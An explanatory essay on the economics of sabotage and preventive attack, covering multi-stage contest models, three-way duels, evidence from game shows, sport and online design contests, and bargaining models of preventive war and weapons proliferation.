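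The last stage works like Münster's single-stage contest, in which sabotage gives all players the same chance of winning. A lead from earlier stages changes only who attacks whom. Suppose that each of three players has four units of sabotage to use in the last stage. If they start it level, each loses four units of output. If player A starts three units ahead, B and C can each aim three units at A and one at each other, while A divides its four equally between them. A then loses six units and B and C lose three each, which cancels A's lead.

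An early lead also fails to save any effort later. When everyone's chances are equal, one more unit of work in the last stage is worth γV to a player, where n is the number of players and

γ = (n − 1) ∫ f(ε)² F(ε)ⁿ⁻² dε.

Here F is the distribution of each player's luck, ε, and f is its density. One unit of sabotage against one rival is worth γV/(n − 1), because it improves a player's position against only that rival, while work improves it against all of them. Neither the value of work nor the value of sabotage depends on what happened earlier. Each player therefore works and sabotages just as much in the last stage whether it was ahead or behind.

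Early work and early sabotage then take effort and bring no benefit, so the players do neither at the second-to-last stage. The same reasoning applies to each earlier stage. Under these assumptions, every subgame perfect equilibrium has this form, which makes the result stronger than the one for the three-player race, where a different equilibrium was possible.

The main restriction is that every player must still be able to win when the last stage begins, whatever happened before. In the example with four units of sabotage each, B and C can cancel a lead of up to six units by directing all their sabotage at A, but they cannot cancel all of a larger one. Gürtler and Münster could not reproduce the attack on the underdog in the general model, because it requires someone to fall out of contention, which makes the mathematics intractable. That result has therefore been shown only for the simple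 race.

### An out-of-reach lead

Gürtler and Münster list four assumptions behind their result that players stay idle in the first round. The most important for attacks on future rivals is that nobody can gain a safe lead in that round.

Suppose work in the first round moves a player three steps instead of one. If the other two do nothing, a player who works gains a lead they cannot close and collects 180 instead of 51, so there is no longer an equilibrium in which nobody works. Gürtler and Münster make this point but do not work out what replaces that equilibrium. They suggest studying leads that are possible but hard to obtain.

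When work is free and all three players work without attacking, they stay level and each expects a payoff of 51. A player who stayed idle instead would fall three steps behind and get nothing, and one who worked but also attacked early would get 27. So the prospect of a safe lead can make players race without making them sabotage each other early, at least when they are all equally fast.

The outcome is different when one player is faster than the others. Suppose player 1 advances four steps in the first round, its rivals advance one each, and everything else stays the same. If the rivals wait, player 1 enters the last round three steps ahead and can no longer lose. There is an equilibrium in which both rivals attack player 1 immediately and player 1 pushes one of them back. The players then enter the last round one step apart, with equal chances, and each expects a payoff of 42, net of the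 cost of two attacks. Neither rival can rely on the other to attack alone, because player 1 would still get out of reach after a single early attack.

If player 1 advances five steps instead of four, two attacks cannot stop it even in the first round, as long as it pushes one of the rivals back. There is an equilibrium in which the rivals do not try. Gürtler and Münster consider neither case, and the exact numbers depend on the size of the steps. But the example suggests that attacking a fast rival early is worthwhile only if the rival can be stopped now but not later.

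### Prizes, rivals and visible rankings

The number of players matters because a leader with only one rival cannot draw attacks from several players. In the two-player version of the race, both players work and attack in both rounds.

Players must also be able to see the ranking after the first round, because otherwise they would not know whom to attack, and working early would be safe. Gürtler and Münster contrast their model with Ishida's (2006), in which two players do not know each other's abilities and a strong player has a reason to hide its strength early on to avoid being attacked. In Gürtler and Münster's model, players know each other's abilities, so they hold back only to avoid a visible lead.

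The remaining assumption is that there is one prize. Gürtler and Münster mention the approach Jack Welch favoured as head of General Electric, under which the worst performers had to leave the firm. If everyone except the last player receives the same reward, players gain nothing by overtaking the leader and may instead sabotage those who are behind.

Hsueh and two co-authors worked out this shift for a single-stage contest with three contestants and three prizes. A contestant's expected reward is the middle prize, plus the chance of coming first times the gap between the top two prizes, minus the chance of coming last times the gap between the bottom two. If the bottom two prizes are equal, the stronger opponent is the better target. If the top two are equal, the weaker opponent is the better target, provided the noise has an increasing failure rate.

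A contestant who wants to avoid last place gains from damaging an opponent only if the two of them would have finished almost level, behind the third. The third is more likely to finish ahead of them if it is the strong one, so damaging the weak opponent helps more. Under further conditions on the prizes, costs and noise, Hsueh and co-authors find an equilibrium in which each contestant attacks only the weaker of its two opponents. Nobody attacks the most able contestant, so the contest is more likely to select it.

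Their model has no earlier round, so it cannot show when the attacks would occur. But if contestants in the last round attacked whoever was behind, an early lead would protect a contestant instead of drawing attacks, and the reason for an idle first round would disappear.

### Holding fire in a three-way duel

The truel is a simpler setting for studying whom to attack and whether to attack at all. Amengual and Toral's *Truels, or the survival of the weakest* gives an example in which A always hits, B hits 80 per cent of the time and C hits half the time. The next shooter is chosen at random, and the last survivor wins.

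Each player aims at the opponent it would rather not face in the duel that follows. C would win 38 per cent of duels with B but only 33 per cent with A, so it aims at A. A and B would each rather face C, so they aim at each other. When everyone shoots at their strongest opponent, A survives 29 per cent of the time, B 35 per cent and C 36 per cent. If they all chose targets at random, the figures would be 43, 35 and 22 per cent.

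The weakest player is not always the most likely to win. When Amengual and Toral drew players' accuracies at random and had every possible group of three compete, the best shots won most often. The best shot is at a disadvantage when the other two are nearly as accurate, and this disadvantage grows as the number of players rises and more of them aim at the best.

When chance decides who shoots next, nobody has a reason to miss on purpose. This can change if the players take turns in the order C, B, A. With the same accuracies, C survives 33 per cent of the time if it begins by aiming at A, 27 per cent if it begins by aiming at B, and 54 per cent if it fires into the air. If C hit its target, the remaining opponent would shoot next. By missing, C lets B and A fight and then gets the first shot at the survivor. *Quantum two and three person duels* gives the same explanation for the classical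 version of the game, where the first shot makes up for the weaker player's poor aim.

The computer scientist Donald Knuth gave another reason for holding fire, which *On the Nash Equilibria of a Simple Discounted Duel* (2023) repeats: if a player passes, an opponent doesn't need to shoot back at that player to survive. But waiting helps C mainly because A and B fear each other more than they fear C, and C is certain to have the next turn. Without that certainty, as when chance picks the shooter, waiting is no longer attractive.

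In Klunover's model of a knockout contest, which represents careers in a political party or a corporation, players unwilling to sabotage are, under certain conditions, more likely to win than those who are willing.

### Why one model favours early attacks and the other delay

An early attack is worthwhile only if a later one would fail. In Amegashie and Runkel's model, the strongest player, player 1, attacks before the semi-finals because it cannot attack later and would have to face player 2 at full strength in the final. In the race, players can attack again in the last round with the same effort, and by then they can see from the ranking whom to attack.

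The number of players left at the end also matters. A knockout final has only two players, so a finalist facing a strong opponent has no one to help sabotage them. In the race, all three players remain, and one who is slightly ahead can expect attacks from both rivals. A player worried about a future leader can therefore rely on the third player to help, as long as the lead stays small enough to overcome.

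A knockout also makes early damage permanent, since a player who loses the semi-final cannot return. The nearest equivalent in the race is an underdog who starts one step behind, because a single setback can put them out of contention. Gürtler and Münster find early sabotage in this case.

Finally, the two models differ in what makes a player a threat. Amegashie and Runkel's player 2 is a threat because of its ability, which it cannot give up. The players in Gürtler and Münster's race are equally able, so each can avoid becoming a target by not moving ahead. They delay because early gains do not last. They would learn nothing about a rival's ability by waiting, because abilities are common knowledge from the beginning in both models.

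## Do people attack their likeliest future rivals?

People readily sabotage strong rivals they are already facing, but there is little evidence that strong players sabotage rivals they have yet to meet. On the television quiz *The Weakest Link*, contestants can vote out a dangerous rival before the final, yet they usually vote out the weakest player. Basketball teams look ahead to their next opponent, but they cannot weaken it. Most other studies concern opponents in the same contest.

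### Voting out a future finalist

Février and Linnemer (2001), in *Strengths of the "Weakest Link"?*, analysed all 36 episodes broadcast in France in the summer of 2001, with 324 contestants. Nine strangers answer questions in turn and build up a common pot. They vote one player out after each of the first seven rounds. The last two play another round, in which winnings are tripled, and then compete for the whole pot. The pot averaged about 29,000 francs (4,500 euros).

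Voting out the best player removes the hardest opponent from the final, but it also makes for a smaller pot, because good players add more to it. This loss shrinks as the rounds run out, so players should start voting against the strongest towards the end. The table gives the number of shows, out of 36, in which players voted out the strongest and the weakest player of the round, measured by the share of correct answers. The last column gives the number expected for any one player if everyone voted at random.

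| Players left | Voted out the strongest | Voted out the weakest | Expected from random votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 24 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 0 | 21 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 21 | 5.1 |
| 6 | 2 | 21 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 3 | 23 | 7.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 24 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 5 | 21 | 12.0 |

Even in the last vote, the strongest player was eliminated in only five shows, and in two of those all three players had answered equally well. Février and Linnemer estimate that answering three quarters of the questions correctly instead of half cut a player's odds of elimination in that vote by more than half. Gürtler and Münster's model of a race also predicts early attacks on the player at the back, but in their model that player is a future threat, while weak players on the show keep the pot smaller.

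Février and Linnemer explain the result partly by the risk of attacking alone. Suppose A is strong and B and C are weak. If B and C both vote against A, they get an even final. But if B votes against A while C votes against B, A can remove B by voting against B too, or by voting against C and then breaking the three-way tie, since the strongest player of the round decides ties. So B should attack A only if C is likely to do the same. The host also asks the players who is not up to standard, which gives them an obvious target to agree on.

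This reasoning does not apply to A. With three players left, A is eliminated only if both of the others vote against A, so A can safely vote against the better of the two. That vote would be the best test of whether the strongest player attacks a future rival, but Février and Linnemer tally the votes each player received without separating out those the strongest player cast. The middle player was eliminated in about ten of the 36 last votes, no more than chance would produce.

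The contestants also made poor use of what they knew. With one exception, only the round just played had a statistically significant effect on the vote, although earlier rounds also revealed who was strong. In the last vote, five of the six estimates for earlier rounds suggest that good past performance made elimination more likely, as anticipatory sabotage would predict, but none is close to significant. With only 36 shows, a modest effect can't be ruled out.

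Players did not hide their ability either. If they had been giving wrong answers on purpose to avoid being voted off in the last vote, their scores should have risen in the next round, when no vote followed, but they fell. In *Signaling strength?*, Haan, Los and Riyanto even found that contestants on the show try to appear more able than they are, which makes sense if they expect the others to remove the weak. In a thesis on votes among three players, Yuan found that results matched theory when only one player could break a tie, but much less well when the tie-breaker was uncertain.

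The show is therefore evidence that people don't generally remove their strongest future rival. The evidence is weaker for contests without a common pot, where a strong rival contributes nothing to the others.

### Looking ahead to the next opponent

Anticipatory sabotage requires players to care about later opponents while still facing the current one. In *Are Competitors Forward Looking in Strategic Interactions?*, Lackner, Stracke and colleagues (2015) tested this with 2,199 playoff games in the National Basketball Association (NBA) from 1984 to 2014, and 682 games in the American college tournament. They measured a team's effort by its fouls relative to its regular-season average, because teams that defend harder commit more fouls. They estimated the next opponent's strength by averaging the strengths of the two teams in the parallel match, weighted by each team's chance of winning.

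Teams tried harder when the next opponent looked weaker. For a favourite, a 10 per cent advantage in strength over the expected next opponent went with about 0.8 per cent more fouls, or roughly a fifth of a foul per game. The increase was about 0.5 per cent for underdogs and 0.3 per cent for all teams together, but both estimates were significant only at the 10 per cent level. The effect was larger in the round before the NBA final, at about 1.5 per cent for favourites and 1.8 per cent for underdogs. It disappeared when a favourite was one defeat away from elimination. The researchers suggest in a VoxEU summary that teams consider future opponents only when their current situation allows it.

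The college games gave similar results after the first round, but in the first round favourites fouled slightly less when their next opponent looked weak, the reverse of the prediction. The published version, *Are competitors forward looking in strategic interactions?* (Lackner, Stracke and colleagues, 2020), adds that the response is stronger when prizes rise more steeply from one stage to the next.

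Teams foul their current opponent and cannot interfere in the parallel match, so this is a test of foresight rather than of attacks on future rivals. But it is relevant to one assumption in Amegashie and Runkel's knockout model, in which the strongest player loses part of the benefit of an easier final because its semi-final opponent also fights harder to get there. The basketball results suggest that opponents do react this way, but only slightly. If the reaction is generally weak, a saboteur would keep more of the benefit than the model implies, but fouls are too rough a measure of effort to show how weak the reaction is.

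### Choosing a target in a three-way duel

Laboratory duels among three people show more directly whom players attack. In *Development and Test of a Model of Conflict in a Truel*, Hartman (1970) recruited 43 groups of three male undergraduates, who could win up to three dollars. Each player started with points and, on every move, secretly chose one of the other two to lose a point. The last player with points left won. Partitions hid the players from one another because Hartman suspected that some players in an earlier experiment had based their first attack on who had won the previous game.

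The two weaker players quite consistently attacked the stronger of their two opponents. The strongest player, to whom Amegashie and Runkel's prediction applies, did so only under some distributions of points. All three were current opponents, but because the game continued until one player was left, attacking the stronger opponent also reduced a later threat.

*How Trump Triumphed* (Castanheira, Huck and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when a dangerous rival may drop out without being attacked. In its model, each of three players fires one shot at another, and the survivors share a prize. One player, Z, also has a known chance of dropping out on its own. Players cannot affect their own survival, so each does best to shoot at the opponent who would otherwise be more likely to survive. If Z's chance of dropping out is higher than its chance of hitting a target, the other two should ignore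 Z and shoot at each other.

In one treatment, Z hits 60 per cent of the time and drops out 70 per cent of the time, while the other players hit 50 and 80 per cent of the time. If all three play as the theory predicts, Z survives 30 per cent of the time and each of the others 20 per cent.

The 129 participants in Berlin aimed far fewer attacks at a player who was likely to drop out than at a similar player who was not. Participants who were better at finding the best reply to computerised opponents followed the prediction more closely. This is good evidence that people choose targets by forecasting who will remain. Castanheira and colleagues calculate that players should also worry about a surviving opponent's accuracy when a second round follows, but their participants played only one round, so the experiment does not show that people attack early.

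They see the same reasoning in the 2016 Republican presidential primaries. They counted 16,047 broadcasts in seven states of advertisements that mentioned a rival, and treated all of them as attacks. Donald Trump led the polls, but Marco Rubio was attacked most before the first three contests. Many commentators expected Trump's campaign to collapse, and by the time rivals concentrated on him he was hard to stop. The pattern is consistent with the other candidates underestimating Trump, but they may also have attacked Rubio because they were competing with him for the same voters.

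### Leaders and current opponents

Attacks on the leader are easier to find once a lead is visible. Gürtler, Münster and Nieken (2013) report in *Information Policy in Tournaments with Sabotage* that leading players suffer more sabotage. According to Chowdhury and Gürtler, the 2013 experiments used three-player contests with several rounds. Players who led at the start of the last round were the main victims, and the prospect of being attacked discouraged players from working in earlier rounds. This supports the model in which players wait and then attack whoever is ahead.

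None of these experiments had a second match running alongside the first, so participants could not attack a rival they had not yet met. A direct test of anticipatory sabotage would put four people of known, unequal strength into a knockout tournament and let each pay to influence the other semi-final before it began.

Sport offers much larger samples, but mostly of two-sided matches, with only one possible victim. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a study by Balafoutas and colleagues of judo world championships, where fighters can break up an opponent's attack by unsporting means at the risk of a penalty. A rule change in 2009 effectively removed the penalty for one such act. Across 1,422 fights, sabotage rose sharply after the change. Lower-ranked fighters used it more, and higher-ranked fighters were targeted more.

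German football shows a similar pattern. In *Sabotage in Tournaments with Heterogenous Contestants*, Prinz, Gürtler and colleagues used betting odds to identify the stronger side in 765 top-division matches between 2005 and 2008. Favourites relied more on successful tackles and underdogs more on fouls. They count fouls as sabotage, whereas Lackner and colleagues treat them as a sign of effort, so comparisons between the two sports need care.

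In both sports, the weaker side sabotages more, and it targets its current opponent. This does not contradict Amegashie and Runkel's model, in which the strongest player interferes only in other players' matches. But it does not support the idea that strong competitors are especially inclined to sabotage.

Close competition also seems to matter. In some races, British racing authorities make better horses carry more weight to even out the field. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite evidence that jockeys in these races are more likely to bump or obstruct other horses. The weights give jockeys more close rivals worth obstructing within the same race.

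Vandegrift and Yavas (2010), in *An Experimental Test of Sabotage in Tournaments*, varied whether participants faced the same opponent repeatedly or a new one each time. Participants with a fixed opponent chose sabotage less often, though those who chose it did more of it. The lower rate could reflect fear of retaliation, even though early damage might seem more worthwhile against a rival they were certain to face again. The contests had two players, and Chowdhury and Gürtler note that the better performers suffered more sabotage, so this is again evidence about current opponents.

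Other experiments help explain why people sabotage at all. *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Harbring and Irlenbusch's laboratory study of repeated contests, found that sabotage rose with the gap between the winner's and loser's pay. Participants sabotaged less when the instructions called it "sabotage", which suggests that moral discomfort restrains some people even when an attack would benefit them.

However, people may sabotage others even without a financial reward. In an experiment that Chowdhury and Gürtler describe, Charness and colleagues paid participants a fixed wage whatever their performance. One group was not told its ranking, a second was, and a third was told its ranking and could also pay to damage other people's results. Feedback improved performance, but participants worked less when sabotage was possible, and some paid to raise their rank although it earned them nothing. The victims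 were competitors in the same ranking, and there was no later stage to prepare for. An early attack outside the laboratory could also be motivated by a desire for a higher current rank, so its timing alone does not prove that the attacker was thinking about a future contest.

Sabotage also depends on how people expect their rival to act. Dato found that men sabotaged more than women in a two-player contest because they expected to suffer more sabotage themselves. The difference disappeared when both groups received the same information about what the opponent might do. The men were responding to an expected attack by a current opponent, which is closer to preemption than to anticipatory sabotage.

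### Rivals who meet again

The largest study comes from Threadless, an online community that runs design contests and lets members rate one another's entries. Riedl, Grad and Lettl (2024), in *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities*, analysed 38 million ratings of more than 150,000 entries by 75,000 people over ten years. Less skilled members tended to promote their own work. As members became more skilled, they shifted towards giving low ratings to their closest competitors, while treating those who posed no threat leniently. Riedl and colleagues used changes in the rating rules and prizes to help rule out other explanations.

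This field evidence comes closest to showing that strong competitors single out strong rivals, but the victims are close competitors in a contest the saboteur has already entered. To detect sabotage, Riedl and colleagues compare a member's ratings in weeks when the member has an entry with the same member's ratings in weeks without one, which they treat as sincere. A member who marked down a talented rival in an off week, with a later contest in mind, would therefore distort the baseline. The method cannot detect anticipatory sabotage and, if it happens, would probably underestimate total sabotage.

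The study follows the victims into later contests. Less skilled members became less likely to take part again after others had marked them down, but highly skilled members became more likely to. Sabotage thus seems to have driven away the saboteurs' weakest rivals, while the strongest came back more often.

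## Is it better to strike early or wait for evidence?

Waiting is better if an attacker can confirm the danger and still stop it. If a later attack would probably fail, an early one can be worthwhile even against a rival that will most likely never become dangerous. States can instead bargain with a rising rival, but nothing binds the rival to the bargain once it is strong. Rivals also hide their progress, so a state may wait too long for proof or attack a rival that posed no threat.

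### A rule for a single attacker

The following rule is only an illustration and comes from no published model. A challenger will become dominant with probability q, which would cost the attacker a loss L. An early attack costs c1 and works with probability s1. A later attack costs c2 and works with probability s2, but the attacker launches it only if the danger has proved real. The attacker should strike early if

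q·s1·L − c1 > q·max(0, s2·L − c2).

Attacking early costs c1 even if the challenger would never have become dominant. An attacker who waits incurs c2 only if the challenger turns out to be a threat and stopping it is worth at least c2.

Suppose L is 100, c1 is 10, c2 is 20 and s1 is 0.8. An early attack is worth 80q − 10. If a late attack is just as likely to work, waiting is worth 60q, so the attacker should strike early only if q is above 0.5, even though the late attack costs twice as much. If a late attack works only half the time, the threshold falls to 0.2. If a late attack cannot work at all, as with the out-of-reach lead in Gürtler and Münster's race, the threshold is 0.125. The attacker would break even at that threshold, although seven out of eight early attacks would hit a challenger that was never going to become dominant.

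The table shows how the threshold for q moves when one assumption changes at a time.

| | Late attack works 80% of the time | Late attack works 50% of the time | Late attack cannot work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule as stated | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| The attacker can try again later if the early attack fails | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.125 |
| The later evidence is wrong 20% of the time | 0.21 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
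| Either attack brings retaliation costing 10 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Retaliation costs 10 early and 40 later | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A successful early attack prevents only half the loss | never | never | 0.25 |

In the third row, the later evidence misses a real danger 20 per cent of the time and raises a false alarm about a harmless challenger just as often. Waiting is then worth less, because the attacker sometimes ignores a real danger and sometimes loses 20 by attacking a harmless challenger. The main reason to wait is to learn something, so an attacker who expects to learn little has less reason to hold back, even though an early attack rests on even less evidence.

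If retaliation does the same damage at either time, it favours waiting, because an early attack always provokes it and a late one does so only if the danger turns out to be real. But a challenger that has become dominant can probably hit back harder. If the attacker loses 10 to an early retaliation and 40 to a late one, the threshold falls from 0.50 to 0.33 when a late attack works 80 per cent of the time. In the other two columns it rises to 0.25, because a late attack is not worth launching there and retaliation doubles the total loss from an early one.

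The last row matters most for sabotage that only delays the challenger. If an early attack would only postpone half the loss, and a late attack would probably work, striking early is not better at any value of q. If the attacker can strike again after the challenger recovers, the threshold in the middle column falls to 0.5, but the first column doesn't change.

### Why a bargain can fail

The rule gives the attacker only two options, attacking the challenger or leaving it alone. States can also negotiate, and because war destroys resources, both would always prefer some division of what they are fighting over to a war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why they may still fail to agree when one is growing stronger.

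Suppose a declining state and a rising state divide one unit of benefits in every period, and each values a unit in the next period at δ times a unit now. Either can start a war, and the winner takes all the benefits from then on. The rising state would win a war with probability p1 in the first period and p2 in any later period. War has a one-time cost of cD for the declining state and cR for the rising state. Let δ = 0.9, so all present and future benefits are together worth 1/(1 − δ) = 10. Let p1 = 0.3, p2 = 0.6 and cD = cR = 1.

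If the declining state attacks at once, it expects 0.7 × 10 − 1, or 6. From the second period on, the rising state could secure 0.6 × 10 − 1, or 5, by fighting, so it will reject any peace that gives it less. Without a war, the declining state can therefore get at most the whole unit now and half of everything afterwards, which is worth 1 + 0.9 × 5, or 5.5. Since 6 is more than 5.5, it attacks.

In general, peace fails if

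δp2 − p1 > (1 − δ)(cD + δcR).

Here the left side is 0.24 and the right side is 0.19.

The war leaves the declining state with 6 and the rising state with 2, out of a possible 10. Both would do better by splitting every unit 0.65 to 0.35, which would give them 6.5 and 3.5. The commitment problem prevents this deal. The rising state would gladly promise the split in the first period, but in the second its share would still be worth only 3.5, and it could get 5 by fighting, so the declining state has no reason to believe the promise.

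Fearon stresses that the two sides need not disagree about who is stronger or misread each other's motives. The declining state fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not fear an attack. In Fearon's example, German leaders before 1914 worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Austria could not have held it to that promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the First World War on its own but thinks it made Berlin more willing to risk war.

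A rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up part of its new strength. Handing over territory or other sources of power can work because the other side keeps them, whereas promises about future behaviour do not help. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way, since a state that gained territory was expected to let others gain some too.

### Fast rises and costly wars

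Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derives a more general condition, from which the inequality above follows. M is what a state can secure by fighting. Bargaining breaks down if the rising state's discounted M for the next period exceeds its current M by more than the two states would together lose by fighting now. In the example, the rising state's M goes from 2 to 5, so the difference is 0.9 × 5 − 2, or 2.5. Fighting now would lose the two states 10 − 6 − 2, or 2, so bargaining breaks down.

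The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. Suppose the rising state's chance of winning grows from 0.3 to 0.6 in three equal steps instead of one. It can then give up the whole unit in each of the first three periods, before it becomes strong enough to demand half. That is worth up to 6.36 to the declining state, so the declining state no longer wants to attack. The same total change in power therefore causes a war if it comes at once but can leave room for a deal if it comes gradually.

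The result depends on how the model treats the losses from war. If war causes a single fixed loss, that loss becomes trivial next to an endless stream of benefits as the states grow more patient, so very patient states would fight over almost any shift in the chance of winning. Powell suggests that it is perhaps more natural to assume that war destroys a fixed share d of all future benefits. Very patient states then fight only if the shift, Δ, satisfies Δ(1 − d) > d. With a shift of 0.3, they would fight a war that destroyed a fifth of future benefits but not one that destroyed a quarter.

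Powell also shows that preemptive attacks follow the same logic. A state that talks instead of attacking gives its opponent the chance to strike first. If a state wins 60 per cent of the time when it attacks and 40 per cent when it is attacked, each decision to keep talking shifts 20 percentage points of the chance of winning to the other side. If war destroys a tenth of the benefits, a shift of that size prevents any stable agreement between patient states.

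A state may also have a reason to attack that does not depend on a shift in power. It may have to keep paying for the forces that deter a rival, and Powell notes that eliminating the threat can look cheaper than deterring it for ever. An attack that only briefly delayed the threat would not remove that expense.

### If the rise may never happen

So far, both states know that the rise is coming. Suppose instead that it has an even chance of happening, and that both will learn in the next period whether it does. The rising state's expected chance of winning is then 0.45 instead of 0.6. The left side of the inequality falls to 0.9 × 0.45 − 0.3 = 0.105, which is below 0.19, so the bargain can hold. The declining state can now expect up to 6.85 from peace, compared with 6 from war. If the rise does happen, the declining state will regret not attacking earlier, but fighting would then bring it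 only 3.

With these numbers, the declining state would need to be about 81 per cent sure of the rise before war became unavoidable. Uncertainty seems to be a strong force for peace, but this depends on an assumption about who gets the benefit of avoiding war. The calculation gives the declining state the best terms that the rising state could credibly accept. In Fearon's own model, the rising state makes all the demands and always pushes the other down to what it could get by fighting. Fearon's condition for war is accordingly much easier to meet:

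δp2 − p1 > cD(1 − δ)².

The right side is now only 0.01, so even the uncertain rise leads to war. The declining state expects 3 after a rise and 6 otherwise, so peace is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 4.5, or 5.05. Under these rules, a 15 per cent chance of the rise is enough to make the declining state attack. Between 15 and 81 per cent, the outcome depends on how well that state expects to bargain later, and the two sides may know very little about this.

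Waiting for evidence does not always help to keep the peace, because what a state learns may give it a better reason to attack. Powell points out that Britain was deeply unsure of Hitler's aims for much of the 1930s and made concessions, hoping to satisfy Germany. As Britain became less uncertain, it became more willing to fight, because it concluded that it faced an opponent it could not accept.

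### Watching a rival get closer

In *Arms Diffusion and War*, Bas and Coe (2012) study a rise whose timing nobody can predict. State A has a powerful new weapon, and state B is trying to obtain it. In each period, B succeeds with probability λ. War now would end the competition, but it imposes lasting costs, cA and cB, in every later period. Until it succeeds, B can offer A the whole of whatever they are dividing. Rearranged, their condition for war is

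λ·δ/(1 − δ) × [Δ − (cA + cB)] > 1 − p + cA,

where p is A's chance of winning while it alone has the weapon and Δ is how far that chance falls once B has it too. The right side is what A sacrifices in each period by fighting instead of accepting B's best offer.

If the shift in power is smaller than the total cost of war, A never attacks, however close B is to success. If it is larger, the decision depends on λ, B's chance of success in the next period. Suppose A's chance of winning would fall from 0.8 to 0.4, each side's cost is 0.05 a period and δ is 0.9. A then attacks only if λ is above about 9 per cent. In earlier models, where the shift was certain, its size and speed determined whether A attacked. Here A can face a large loss and still not attack, because the loss is unlikely to come soon.

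A weapons programme usually becomes more likely to succeed as it advances. Bas and Coe show that A's case for attacking then grows stronger over time, so A may prefer to put off the costs of war until B seems close. But B may succeed before A attacks. If B's chance of success is 1 per cent in the first period and then 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 per cent, A waits for five periods and attacks in the sixth. By then there is a 23 per cent chance that B has already succeeded. Bas and Coe call a rival that succeeds before the attack "lucky", and its success can surprise A even if A judged the odds correctly.

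B has a good reason to hide how far it has got. If A could watch every step, it could wait and attack just before the last one. Without that information, A has to spread its estimate of when B will finish over many possible dates, and no single period may look urgent enough to attack. Secrecy therefore gives B more time for a lucky breakthrough and may prevent an attack altogether. Assuring A that progress is slow would not work, because B would say so even if it were fast. Inspections that A can trust are more useful to B, at least while B's progress is slow.

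War can also break out before either side has the weapon, if both have a fairly good idea of what it will do and one expects it to shift the balance of power against them. If both are equally likely to get it first and would gain equally from it, the expected shift in power is zero. The danger grows if they expect a war once one of them has the weapon, because they would then avoid less damage by keeping the peace now. Bas and Coe argue that such early wars should be rare when nobody knows what the next important technology will be. Most new technologies change the balance of power only slightly, so a state with no better information should expect a small shift.

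This is the closest these models come to anticipatory sabotage of a rival whose strength is still a forecast, but the attack in the model is a war that settles everything. Bas and Coe mention a limited attack as an alternative that would lower B's chance of success for a while. It would do less damage but might need repeating. They leave it out for simplicity, arguing that costly fighting would occur for the same reasons either way, so their model doesn't compare war with repeated sabotage. They also assume that B always tries to get the weapon and that no agreement to stop it could be monitored.

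### When silence looks suspicious

In Bas and Coe's *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), B decides whether to invest in a two-stage programme. B completes the first stage with probability ε in each period and the second with probability λ. In each period, A learns which stage B has reached with probability σ. The case of interest is where A would attack at once if it knew that B was in the second stage, but would rather wait if B was still in the first.

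If A learns that B is still in the first stage, its suspicion falls to zero. If it learns nothing, its suspicion grows, because B may have moved on unnoticed. After i periods without news, A's estimate that B has reached the second stage is

S/(1 + S), where S = ε(α + α² + … + αⁱ) and α = (1 − λ)/(1 − ε).

With ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.2, A's estimate is 8 per cent after one silent period, 26 per cent after five and 36 per cent after ten. It never goes above 44 per cent, because a programme that had been in the second stage for long would probably have produced a weapon, which A would have noticed. If the first stage is at least as easy as the second, this limit disappears and A eventually becomes almost certain that the programme is in the second stage.

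Bas and Coe show that A waits for a certain number of silent periods and then attacks. They call the attack a mistaken war if it turns out that B never left the first stage. If A attacked after five silent periods in the example, 74 per cent of its attacks would be mistaken. These attacks would still be rational if the expected loss from waiting were large enough, just as an early attack in the simple rule can be worthwhile when q is low.

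The larger the shift in power and the cheaper the war, the sooner A loses patience. Both make mistaken wars more likely and make B less likely to get the weapon. Other changes have less obvious effects:

- **A harder programme.** A small setback to B lowers its chance of success. A large one usually also leads A to wait longer before attacking, and the extra time can be worth more to B than the setback cost it.
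- **Better monitoring.** A becomes more patient and makes fewer mistakes. But good news restarts A's clock, so if monitoring is poor and A is impatient to begin with, an improvement can give B more time and make it more likely to succeed.

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* warns that delaying a rival's programme, or watching it more closely, may encourage the outcome it is meant to prevent. Sabotage that slows a rival is less useful if it also leads the saboteur to relax.

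All of this assumes that the two states make no deal. In a separate theory of such deals, Bas and Coe find that states are most likely to reach one when a programme is rudimentary or when it seems close to success. A late deal has to be more generous to the state that gives up its programme, but it is backed by the threat of immediate conflict instead of sanctions. A state that expects a generous late offer will turn down an early one, which can keep its programme going.

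### A rival that can arm in secret

In Fearon's model, the rising state grows stronger whatever anyone does. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014), by contrast, treats the largest and fastest shifts in power as the result of a decision to arm, so the threat of a preventive attack can stop the rival from arming.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that the rival loses 1 by arming and, if arming works, takes 4 from the other state. The other state loses 2 if it fights a preventive war. If it can see the rival arming, it will attack, because losing 2 is better than losing 4. The rival knows this and does not arm, so there is no war.

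Now suppose that the other state detects arming only some of the time. The rival keeps its gain only if it goes undetected, so it is still deterred if

(chance of going undetected) × 4 ≤ 1,

that is, if the other state detects arming at least 75 per cent of the time. Debs and Monteiro call such a signal sufficiently informative.

With a detection rate of 50 per cent, no stable outcome has both sides acting predictably. If the rival never armed, the other state would not attack without evidence, so the rival would gain by arming. If the rival always armed, the other state would always attack, and arming would be a waste. Both therefore randomise. Assuming war leaves the rival no worse off than the terms it would otherwise have to accept, the rival arms two thirds of the time. When the other state sees no evidence, it attacks half the time, and half of those attacks hit a rival that has not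 armed.

Attacks without evidence are more often mistaken when the attacker loses less by fighting. If the preventive war brings a loss of 1 instead of 2, the rival arms only 40 per cent of the time. The other state still attacks half the time when it sees no evidence of arming, because the rival would arm more often if it attacked less. Three quarters of these attacks are mistaken. A state that can attack easily is better at discouraging secret programmes, but it is also more likely to attack a rival that has none.

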